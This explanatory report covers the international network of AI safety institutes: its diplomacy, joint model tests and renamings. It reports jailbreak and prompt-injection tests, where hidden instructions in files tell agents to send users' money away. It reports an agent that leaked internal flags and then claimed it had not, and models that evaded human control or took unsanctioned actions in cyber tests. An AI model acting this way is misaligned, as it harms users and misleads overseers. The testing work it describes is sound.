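# The International Network of AI Safety Institutes as Science Diplomacy

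## What is the network, and what is science diplomacy?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Its ten members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and in December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Most of their joint work is technical. They compare methods for testing AI models, run tests together and publish advice for other testers. But the members are government bodies, so their cooperation is also a matter of foreign policy. "Science diplomacy" is the usual term for both scientific work that plays a part in relations between states and diplomacy that makes scientific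 work possible.

### What an AI safety institute does

The members differ in name, size and legal standing, but many follow a model that the UK and the US introduced in 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) examines the three earliest AI safety institutes (AISIs), those of the UK, the US and Japan. All three are technical bodies inside government with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI. They have no power to regulate, so they cannot fine a company or keep a product off the market.

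The institutes' central activity is safety evaluation. Staff give an AI model a range of tasks and record how it performs, to learn whether it could, for instance, help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. The institutes also do research, write guidelines and standards, and act as go-betweens for government, industry and foreign counterparts.

Without legal powers, an institute needs the developer's consent to test a model before release. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US institute, said that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on such tests, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In November 2024, TIME reported that the US and UK institutes had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before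 its release. They measured its biological, cyber and programming abilities and tried to get past the safeguards that should make it refuse harmful requests. Both found that users could routinely get past those safeguards.

CSIS compared this role with that of the US agency that crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. Carmakers quote these ratings in their advertising, and AI companies might welcome a government tester because they could do the same with its results. The comparison is limited because the car agency also sets binding safety standards and can force recalls. Critics cited by Araujo and colleagues worry that the institutes' narrow focus on advanced models leaves out fairness and bias, that the institutes duplicate the work of existing standards bodies, and that closeness to industry could affect their impartiality.

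The British institute came first, growing out of the Foundation Model Taskforce that the UK government announced in April 2023. The taskforce was named after the large general-purpose models that underlie products such as chatbots. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The US announced its own institute at the same time and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. In the Bletchley Declaration, published on the summit's opening day, the governments present expressed particular concern about highly capable general-purpose models, including their deliberate misuse and failures to control them.

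The UK institute started with far more money than the US one. Araujo and colleagues put the UK institute's funding at about £100 million and the US institute's at $10 million, with around a dozen staff. The UK institute was still larger in March 2026, when the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) estimated staff numbers at about 200 in the UK, 60 in the US and 30 in Japan.

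Governments that followed often adapted an existing body. Singapore gave the role to its Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre. The EU participates through its AI Office, which does much of what an AISI does but is also a regulator with powers under the AI Act. The network therefore includes offices that can only advise and at least one that can enforce the law.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

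At first the institutes cooperated in pairs. The US and the UK signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, the US opened a dialogue with the EU AI Office, and the UK made arrangements with Canada and France. At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and said cooperation "may include" exchanging information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, and building tests and data sets together. They also wanted their technical methods to be complementary and interoperable, so that one institute could use another's results. CSIS pointed out that the statement set no specific goals and no mechanism for reaching them.

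The network's initial members differed slightly from the signatories of the Seoul statement. On 18 September 2024, four months after the statement, the U.S. Department of Commerce named the ten members in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). The list included Kenya, which had not signed the statement, but not Germany or Italy, which had.

The department gave no reason, and the obvious explanations explain little. Germany had no institute at the time, but one was not strictly required. The department also invited experts from any "equivalent government-backed scientific office", and CSIS took the presence of France, Kenya and Australia as a sign that more institutes were still to come. Germany and Italy are represented through the EU AI Office, but so is France, which joined in its own right.

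Kenya had already been involved in international AI policy. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* lists it among the signatories of a separate, broader statement made at Seoul by 27 countries and the EU. InterMedia, a journal of media policy, noted that Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, was one of six Africans on the 39-member body that advised the UN secretary-general on AI. Thigo also represented Kenya, the only African member, in San Francisco, according to *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* by KBC, the national broadcaster. Without Kenya, the founding members would all have been rich economies. This may have mattered to governments that had promised to share the benefits of AI around the world, though none of them gave it as the reason for including Kenya.

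Germany has since moved towards membership. In June 2026 its National Security Council approved an institute, as dpa reported in *Germany to set up AI safety institute*. The legal research group LawAI described the new body as purely non-regulatory and read Germany's joint statements with the UK and France as a sign that it should join the international network. By July 2026 it had not joined, and the network still had its original ten members.

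### What the members agreed at the launch

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the network's first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024. Officials from the ten members met with AI companies, academics, civil society groups and scientists from some governments outside the network. China was not a member, and TIME called its absence notable.

The main product was a mission statement, in which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". The members chose four priorities:

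- Research: to advance, with the wider scientific community, the study of what advanced AI systems can do and what risks they pose, and to share the most relevant results.
- Testing: to work towards common best practices for testing advanced systems, possibly through joint testing exercises and the exchange of results from tests at home.
- Guidance: to encourage shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
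- Inclusion: to involve countries at all levels of development, by giving them information and technical tools in a form they can use.

The statement is worded cautiously. Members "plan" and "intend" to act in line with their existing mandates, and each of the four priorities is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so an institute can withhold a test result without breaking a promise. The statement is not based on a treaty and sets no binding duties, deadlines or means of enforcement. It also doesn't provide for a budget, a secretariat, a voting rule or a procedure for admitting new members. It represents the position of the heads of technical offices, who could not have bound their governments to much more.

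Shortly before the launch, CSIS explained why governments might still find such an arrangement worth their staff's time. AI rules already used words that nobody had defined in technical terms, such as "robust" and "trustworthy" in the G7's code of conduct. If the institutes agreed on how to measure robustness, each government could still decide how much of it to require, but all would use the same measure. Companies would not have to prove that a product is safe by a different measure in each of ten jurisdictions. The institutes could also divide up research that each would otherwise pay for alone.

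The think tank's third reason was national interest. The EU AI Office was then preparing a code of practice for the largest models, almost all of which came from US companies. In the network, American officials would meet with the people drafting the code.

The US, through its AISI, was the network's first chair. On the same occasion, it announced a domestic taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), with experts from bodies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the taskforce was meant to maintain American leadership in AI and prevent adversaries from misusing American innovation. The US AISI was also to chair the taskforce, so the same office led both an international scientific forum and an effort to protect a national advantage.

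The most tangible result was money. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video that AI produces. The members had drawn up a joint research agenda on the subject, covering harms such as fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse imagery. The US pledged $3.8 million through its development agency, USAID, for safe and responsible AI in partner countries, including research on synthetic content. The Knight Foundation promised $3 million, South Korea $1.8 million a year for four years and Australia about $1.4 million a year. The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropies finance together, added $1 million, and the Omidyar Network $250,000. The total counts only one year of the Korean and Australian money, and the Korean pledge alone comes to $7.2 million over four years. The pledges were for research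 by the funders and grantees, and none was a budget for the network itself.

The members also presented a pilot test of one AI model and issued the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), which lists six qualities that a risk assessment should have. The EU AI Office coordinated the statement's drafting with the UK, according to the European Commission.

An assessment should be actionable, meaning that its results can lead directly to a decision. One way to achieve this is to set in advance how much risk is tolerable and which countermeasures follow if a system exceeds that level. An assessment should also be transparent about its methods and results, allowing for security, privacy and trade secrets. To be comprehensive, it should connect a model's abilities to harms that could occur in real use, and weigh the benefits too. A multistakeholder assessment draws on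 specialists in the relevant risk, companies and people the system may affect, as well as computer scientists. An iterative assessment continues through development and after release, because new flaws appear when a model becomes part of other products. Reproducible assessments are documented well enough for an outsider to repeat them and check the results.

Of the six, reproducibility matters most for work across borders, because an institute can rely on a foreign result only if it could in principle obtain the same result. The members did not bind themselves to any of this, and kept the "flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt" risk assessments under their own national frameworks.

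### Later meetings

The network has met five times since the launch:

- Paris, February 2025
- Vancouver, July 2025
- San Diego, December 2025
- New Delhi, February 2026
- Seoul, July 2026

The UK's institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, announced the New Delhi meeting in advance in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Japan AI Safety Institute, which took part, confirmed that the meeting took place and counted it as the network's fifth. The UK institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Seoul meeting, the latest on the public record as of early December 2026.

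### Three senses of science diplomacy

Scientists and diplomats worked together long before anyone classified the ways they do so. The most widely used classification comes from *New Frontiers in Science Diplomacy*, published in 2010 by the Royal Society (the UK's national academy of sciences) and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). It distinguishes three activities that had all been called "science diplomacy".

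Science in diplomacy is the use of scientific advice in foreign policy and negotiations. The standard example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two UN bodies set up in 1988. Scientists review the published climate research for the panel, and governments use their findings when negotiating climate agreements.

In diplomacy for science, governments agree to let researchers do together what no country could easily do alone. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, needed a treaty-level agreement, which China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the US signed in 2006. Among other things, they had to settle who would pay, who would build which parts and who would own the resulting knowledge.

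Science for diplomacy is the reverse: the cooperation is meant to improve relations between governments, especially where those relations are poor. SESAME, a research centre in Jordan, has Iran, Israel and the Palestinian Authority among its members. Scientists whose governments may not recognise one another share its main instrument, a synchrotron, which is a particle accelerator that produces intense light for studying materials. The Royal Society and the AAAS argued that science suits this purpose because its standards of evidence and openness are the same everywhere, so people can work together without first settling their political differences. Whether trust among scientists then spreads to their governments is a separate question and much harder to test.

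A project can involve more than one kind of science diplomacy. ITER goes back to the Geneva summit of 1985, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed cooperation on fusion as one of the few things the US and the Soviet Union could agree on. It began largely as science for diplomacy, but by 2006 it was mainly diplomacy for science, aimed at getting a reactor built.

In 2025 the two bodies revised the scheme in *Science Diplomacy in an Era of Disruption*, written for a world of sharper rivalry between states. They reduced the three senses to two, science impacting diplomacy and diplomacy impacting science. The first covers scientific advice and scientific bridge-building, and the second covers diplomacy for science. "Diplomacy for science" suggests help, but the new wording also includes diplomacy that harms science, such as a visa ban or an export control on laboratory equipment.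 The older scheme still has the advantage of separating advising a government from improving its relations with another, since a scientific body may do the first very well without affecting the second.

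## What have the joint tests done and found?

The network has published three joint testing exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a test of AI models in ten languages in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. Singapore and South Korea ran their own test in 2026. All four were trials of testing methods, meant to find out whether different teams testing the same model would get the same result and, if not, why. The scores are for models of the time and don't show what current models can do.

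### The pilot

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that Meta had released for anyone to download. Their experts met weekly, and other members gave advice. They used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The members knew that two of these were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), that did not matter for a study of how to test together.

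One of the easy benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a number, and a program compares that number with the correct answer. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples first, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. Even so, Singapore at first measured 89.9% accuracy, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%.

The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes. One was parsing, the step in which the scoring program searches the model's text for the final answer. A program that matches only "1250" may mark a correct answer of "$1,250.00" as wrong. The other was the limit on how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model can produce. A model that reasons step by step can reach the limit before it gets to its answer.

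After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The standard GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so if Singapore used them all, the same model got about 83 more answers right. The UK's score stayed 1.6 points below the American one. That gap is larger than the published margins of error combined (0.6 and 0.5 points), so a small difference in method may have remained.

The reading test, SQuAD 2.0, produced a gap that no debugging could close. The model reads a passage and answers a question about it, but some questions have no answer in the passage, and the model should then decline to give one. The score, called F1, combines precision (P), the share of the model's words that match the reference answer, with recall (R), the share of the reference answer that the model gave:

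F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference answer is "Norman Conquest" and the model writes "Norman Conquest of England", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Instructions to keep answers short can therefore raise a model's score without improving its understanding of the passage.

The UK gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and measured 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US gave no examples but asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time tuning detailed instructions to the benchmark, and got 82.7. Each score was right for its set-up, but a law that applied only to models scoring above 80 would cover this model if regulators used the US score and not if they used the UK one. The institutes responded by reporting how scores varied across prompting strategies, and discussed registering their methods before a test.

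The US alone ran the last benchmark, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, all the worked examples were in English. Members thought native speakers could help make such a test more balanced.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise relied on those native speakers. Nine of the ten members took part, all except the US. Singapore led the work, jointly with Japan and the UK according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The full report came out in June 2025, and *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) presents it under the network's new name.

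The members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions). Singapore ran the tests, and speakers of each language then judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning that it was relevant and would not help someone planning harm.

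On average, they accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's; the report does not link the scores to the models' names. Other languages mostly scored slightly below English, within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The models performed worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of them. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below it for the other.

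The exercise also tested whether labour could be saved by using a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. Its verdicts differed from the human ones by more than 5% in six of the ten languages, with the widest gaps in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). The most common disagreement arose when the judge model accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man, and the response mentioned legal and ethical concerns but explained what the test would require. The judge model accepted it because of the warning, while the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the act. Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard, since graders sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

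Some differences came from national law rather than language or software. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but graded the responses with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so there was nothing to infringe. Two institutes can therefore agree on every technical setting and still need different answer keys.

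The results come from one run per language, and most languages had few graders. Repeat runs in English and Japanese were reasonably consistent. Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese prompts independently, to see whether a different computing environment changed the results.

### Agents, fraud and leaked data

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are AI models set up to plan and carry out tasks with software tools such as email or a web browser. It was the largest exercise that members had run, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The same nine members took part. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the cybersecurity tests.

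*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were no longer included. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools they needed. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea translated tasks and tools into their languages and graded the results.

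In some tasks the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent opened contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The leak tests also included innocent requests that the agent could easily mishandle, such as posting tweets from a file when one of them contained a password.

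The pass rate is the share of tasks that human graders marked as passed. The larger, closed-weight model passed about 57% of tasks in its best language and averaged about 46% across languages. The smaller, open-weight model passed about 35% in its best language and averaged about 23%.

An agent could fail a task without doing harm, either by refusing an innocent request or, in some tasks, by being unable to operate its tools. Such breakdowns affected about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. Small differences between languages could be due to chance. With 156 tasks, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and each agent attempted each task only once.

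The discrepancy rate is the share of tasks, among those a human was able to grade, on which a judge model and the human disagreed about whether the agent passed. One judge model disagreed with the humans on about 23% of tasks on average and the other on about 28%, with the highest rates in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Both models classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another case, a judge model recorded that the agent had started on a harmful task but still graded the result as an "outright refusal".

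The judge models were too lenient in most languages but stricter than the humans in Mandarin, so testers cannot correct the scores by subtracting a constant. The instructions given to the judge models may be part of the problem. France's institute noticed that they asked the models to work out the type of task, which the testers already knew. It tried instructions that dropped this question and added one about whether the agent's tools had failed.

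### What the cybersecurity tests taught about method

The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. Two open-weight models attempted "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the agent must find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a practice system. The testers changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results.

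On the harder of two sets of puzzles, one agent used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Doubling the limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, because the agent had been using its tokens on unproductive approaches. A more capable model might make better use of extra tokens, in which case a low limit would hide what it can do. UK AISI therefore advises testers to use a comparable model to find out beforehand when extra tokens stop helping.

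Faulty test environments were harder to spot. The agents ran into bugs, such as missing or incorrect files, on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the bugs may have lowered their scores. A tester who looked only at the final score would blame the model for all these failures.

On the easier set of puzzles, one agent was inconsistent on 49% of the tasks, solving them on some attempts but not on others, and the other agent was inconsistent on 57%. The uncertainty in the results shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The fraud and leak results rest on single attempts, which is a reason for caution about them.

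The published accounts of this exercise disagree about which model did worse at higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random. Seah and colleagues report that the model they call E did worse and that Model F was barely affected, while UK AISI reports the reverse. The full report is more likely to be right, since it includes the statistical analysis.

### The absence of the US

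The US helped lead the pilot, but the reports on the next two exercises do not list it as a participant or give a reason. A new administration took office in January 2025 and in February cancelled plans for staff of the US institute to attend the Paris summit, according to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). The report on the language exercise came out that same month, so the cancellation may be related to the US's omission from it. But testing a model does not require attending a summit, and Reuters did not mention the exercise.

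The US stayed in the network. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among those present in Vancouver in July 2025, when the network published the agent tests. One set of cybersecurity puzzles ran on software from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US institute's name since June 2025. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025 (NIST, 2026).

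The number of participants is also unclear. Japan AISI counts ten countries in the two exercises. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) refers to "9 other members" in the agent tests, which also makes ten. Neither source identifies the tenth. The institutes may have counted the American software as a contribution, or given the size of the whole network.

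### Singapore and South Korea compare results

The Singaporean and South Korean institutes then tested the same agents separately, each using its own software. They again looked for leaks of sensitive data, but this time nobody tried to trick the agents. The agents did routine office work, such as welcoming a new employee, handling a refund or booking a flight, and came across passwords, customer records or internal notes while doing it.

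The first results, in January 2026, differed widely. Singapore found that the best agent did everything correctly and safely in 39% of runs, while South Korea found 8%. Singapore AISI attributed the gap to differences in the set-up and in the software that connects the model to its tools.

The institutes then revised the test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports the results. Each institute wrote six scenarios, and both ran all twelve scenarios ten times per agent, using the same grading criteria and judge model. The table shows in how many runs the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

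| Scenarios | Agent | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Singapore | A | 10 of 60 (16.7%) | 9 of 60 (15.0%) |
| Written by Singapore | B | 35 of 60 (58.3%) | 21 of 60 (35.0%) |
| Written by Singapore | C | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 16 of 60 (26.7%) |
| Written by South Korea | A | 12 of 56 (21.4%) | 12 of 60 (20.0%) |
| Written by South Korea | B | 20 of 55 (36.4%) | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |
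| Written by South Korea | C | 10 of 52 (19.2%) | 11 of 60 (18.3%) |

Five of the six pairs are close, and some of the remaining difference comes from how the institutes counted runs. Both counted 12 successes for Agent A on the South Korean scenarios, but Singapore excluded four unfinished runs from its total. The large gap, for Agent B on Singapore's scenarios, comes from correctness. The agent was fully safe in 60 runs in Singapore and 59 in South Korea, but fully correct in only 35 runs in Singapore and 21 in South Korea.

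Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software, even after efforts to align it. Similar totals can also hide differences. For example, on the South Korean scenarios, Agent C was fully correct in 34 of the 52 runs that Singapore counted, but in 30 of South Korea's 60. The institutes' results still agreed much more closely than in January. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from aligning the software better, because the institutes had also changed the scenarios and the choice of agents.

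The testers scored correctness and safety separately because an agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything through it. If an agent did not get far enough to face a risk, they marked the safety check "not applicable". In South Korea's January runs, 82% of the weakest agent's safety checks were marked this way, so its safety score was little evidence of how safely it behaves.

The institutes also gave the judge model narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contained any API keys (codes that give a program access to a service). In the January sample, the judge model and human reviewers disagreed on 6 to 7% of correctness verdicts but on 18% of safety verdicts. Judging safety requires checking what an agent does as well as what it writes about itself. In one refund case, an agent noted that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags. It then listed the flags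 in its message to the customer and reported that it had not revealed them.

### Models that no joint test has covered

The network has not announced a fourth joint test. When the UK AI Security Institute described the July 2026 meeting in Seoul, it mentioned new guidance for testers and plans for more guidance on agents, but no new joint test.

None of the published exercises tested a frontier model before its release, although those are the tests where governments most need reliable answers. Some members do such work outside the network, as the US and UK did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI says it has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, and its agreements with them allow testing in classified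 settings.

In the pilot, three institutes resolved a gap of more than six points because they could read one another's code and logs. They could not have worked out from the scores alone whether the model, the parser or the token limit was responsible. The logs were safe to share because the pilot used a public model and school mathematics. Logs from an unreleased model could contain trade secrets or working instructions for a cyberattack, and the network has not yet shown that ten governments would share those.

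## What changed when "safety" left the names?

In 2025 the UK institute, the US institute and then the network took new names without "safety". The two governments gave different reasons, and the work did not always change with the name.

### The UK institute

The UK was the first to change its institute's name, from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after the AI summit in Paris. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

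The institute gained a criminal misuse team, to work with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It also narrowed its scope and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But a critic quoted by the news site UKAuthority said the government had promised to tackle a wider range of harms through the institute and now risked leaving them unaddressed. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, saw a turn towards military and security uses of AI, and warned that AI models themselves have security weaknesses.

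Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department would deal with bias through other programmes. He also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

The institute kept studying such risks. In December 2025 it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of two years of testing. It had tested more than 30 models and found that they were getting better at evading human control, according to a summary by the regulatory news service MLex (2025). In August 2026 the institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). So Kyle was largely right about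 the testing of dangerous abilities, though not about bias.

### The US institute

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick presented the change as relief for industry, whereas Kyle had presented his as a sharper focus on risk. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

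Much of the old institute's work survived. CAISI stayed within NIST and kept the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie called this a continuation of the "core mission under a new name". Paulo Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick promised both to uphold national security standards and to stop them from limiting innovators.

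The mandate also covered competition and foreign policy. CAISI was to assess adversaries' AI systems, including any hidden backdoors, and track international competition in AI. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure US dominance of international AI standards. This puts CAISI in an odd position in the network, because one of its partners, the EU AI Office, is a regulator with powers over American companies.

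CAISI has since worked on both parts of its mandate. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said that work with NIST had given it insights into two new vulnerabilities in its systems. A sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems an agent could access and impersonate the agent's user on other websites. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks, and evaluations of Chinese models, including how far they repeat Communist Party narratives. One of CAISI's stated aims was to "shape the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI".

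Cooperation with the UK also continued. In 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed leading US models, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

By October 2026 the US body had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that the department had ordered staff to use the term in emails, speeches and official titles. The six tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

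Other changes in 2026 may matter more than the name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. Two former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Later in November it published draft guidance for testers, but the guidance did not assess any particular model.

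### The network

The members confirmed the network's new name at their San Diego meeting in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "evolving priorities" and the need for measurement to keep pace with the technology. It lists no tasks that the members would drop. However, the network's original mission statement covered the risks of advanced AI as well as its capabilities, whereas the announcement does not contain the word "risk". It describes testing as a way to build public trust, so that more people adopt AI and the economy benefits.

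The UK also became Network Coordinator. The announcement said only that the UK would help shape rigorous approaches to measurement, and did not define the coordinator's powers. The UK AI Security Institute later described the role as lasting for 2026 and said it would use the position to turn the members' shared lessons into detailed guidance. Its account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul did not name a coordinator for 2027.

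When the members published a list of points they agreed on in February 2026, the US also stated its own aims. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI took part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It added that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

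British officials described the same network differently. Adam Beaumont, the UK institute's interim director, said companies develop and deploy AI globally, so governments must evaluate it globally too. The UK also had national ambitions. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wanted the country to "lead from the front" and "shape the global future of AI". But only the US tied the technical work to a contest with authoritarian governments. The list that both governments promoted covers how to run and report a test and contains nothing about American values or authoritarian influence.

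### What the members agree on

The February list has eight points:

- Decide what a test is for before running it.
- Report the methods fully enough for others to repeat the test.
- Choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in expected use.
- Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Describe each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
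- State the uncertainty, and test under realistic conditions.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these points match lessons from the joint tests.

The members and AI companies left five questions open. One was whether evaluators should use "risk models", which are theories of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. Supporters said risk models tie tests to concrete scenarios. Others pointed out that some evaluations, such as those on public benchmarks, don't measure risk. The other questions were what to prioritise when money and time are short, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them.

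Four members then wrote papers in a series on these themes. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole system in realistic conditions, and recommended measuring both the result and how the system reaches it. France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to start with the decision a test should inform, and to run light tests before expensive ones. Canada's paper cites the EU AI Office's paper when discussing which risks to test for.

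*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, recommends that evaluators be open by default and disclose their methods, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in their results, and any conflicts of interest. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a score of 87 would not be good evidence that another model is better.

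But full disclosure can do harm. A published set of questions about building weapons could help someone build one, a record of successful jailbreaks shows attackers how to repeat them, and developers may train later models on published test questions. ISED therefore suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers. It names the network's members among those who could receive jailbreak methods securely. The paper does not report that the members already exchange such material.

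### Advice for outside testers

In July 2026 the network completed its first detailed guidance, *Best Practice* by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often a language model, grades the answers, and assumes that evaluators use existing tests. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, draft guidelines by CAISI, and repeatedly refers readers to them.

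One of its most useful passages explains when to hold test settings constant and when to fit them to each model. The network separates generating answers from scoring them. Scoring should always use the same criteria and graders for every model. Otherwise, a difference in scores may come from the graders, as with the pilot's parsing problem.

How evaluators should generate the answers depends on the purpose of the test. They should hold prompts and settings constant if they want to know how a particular prompt works with a particular model. To learn what a model can do, they should look for the prompts and settings that bring out its best performance, even if these differ between models.

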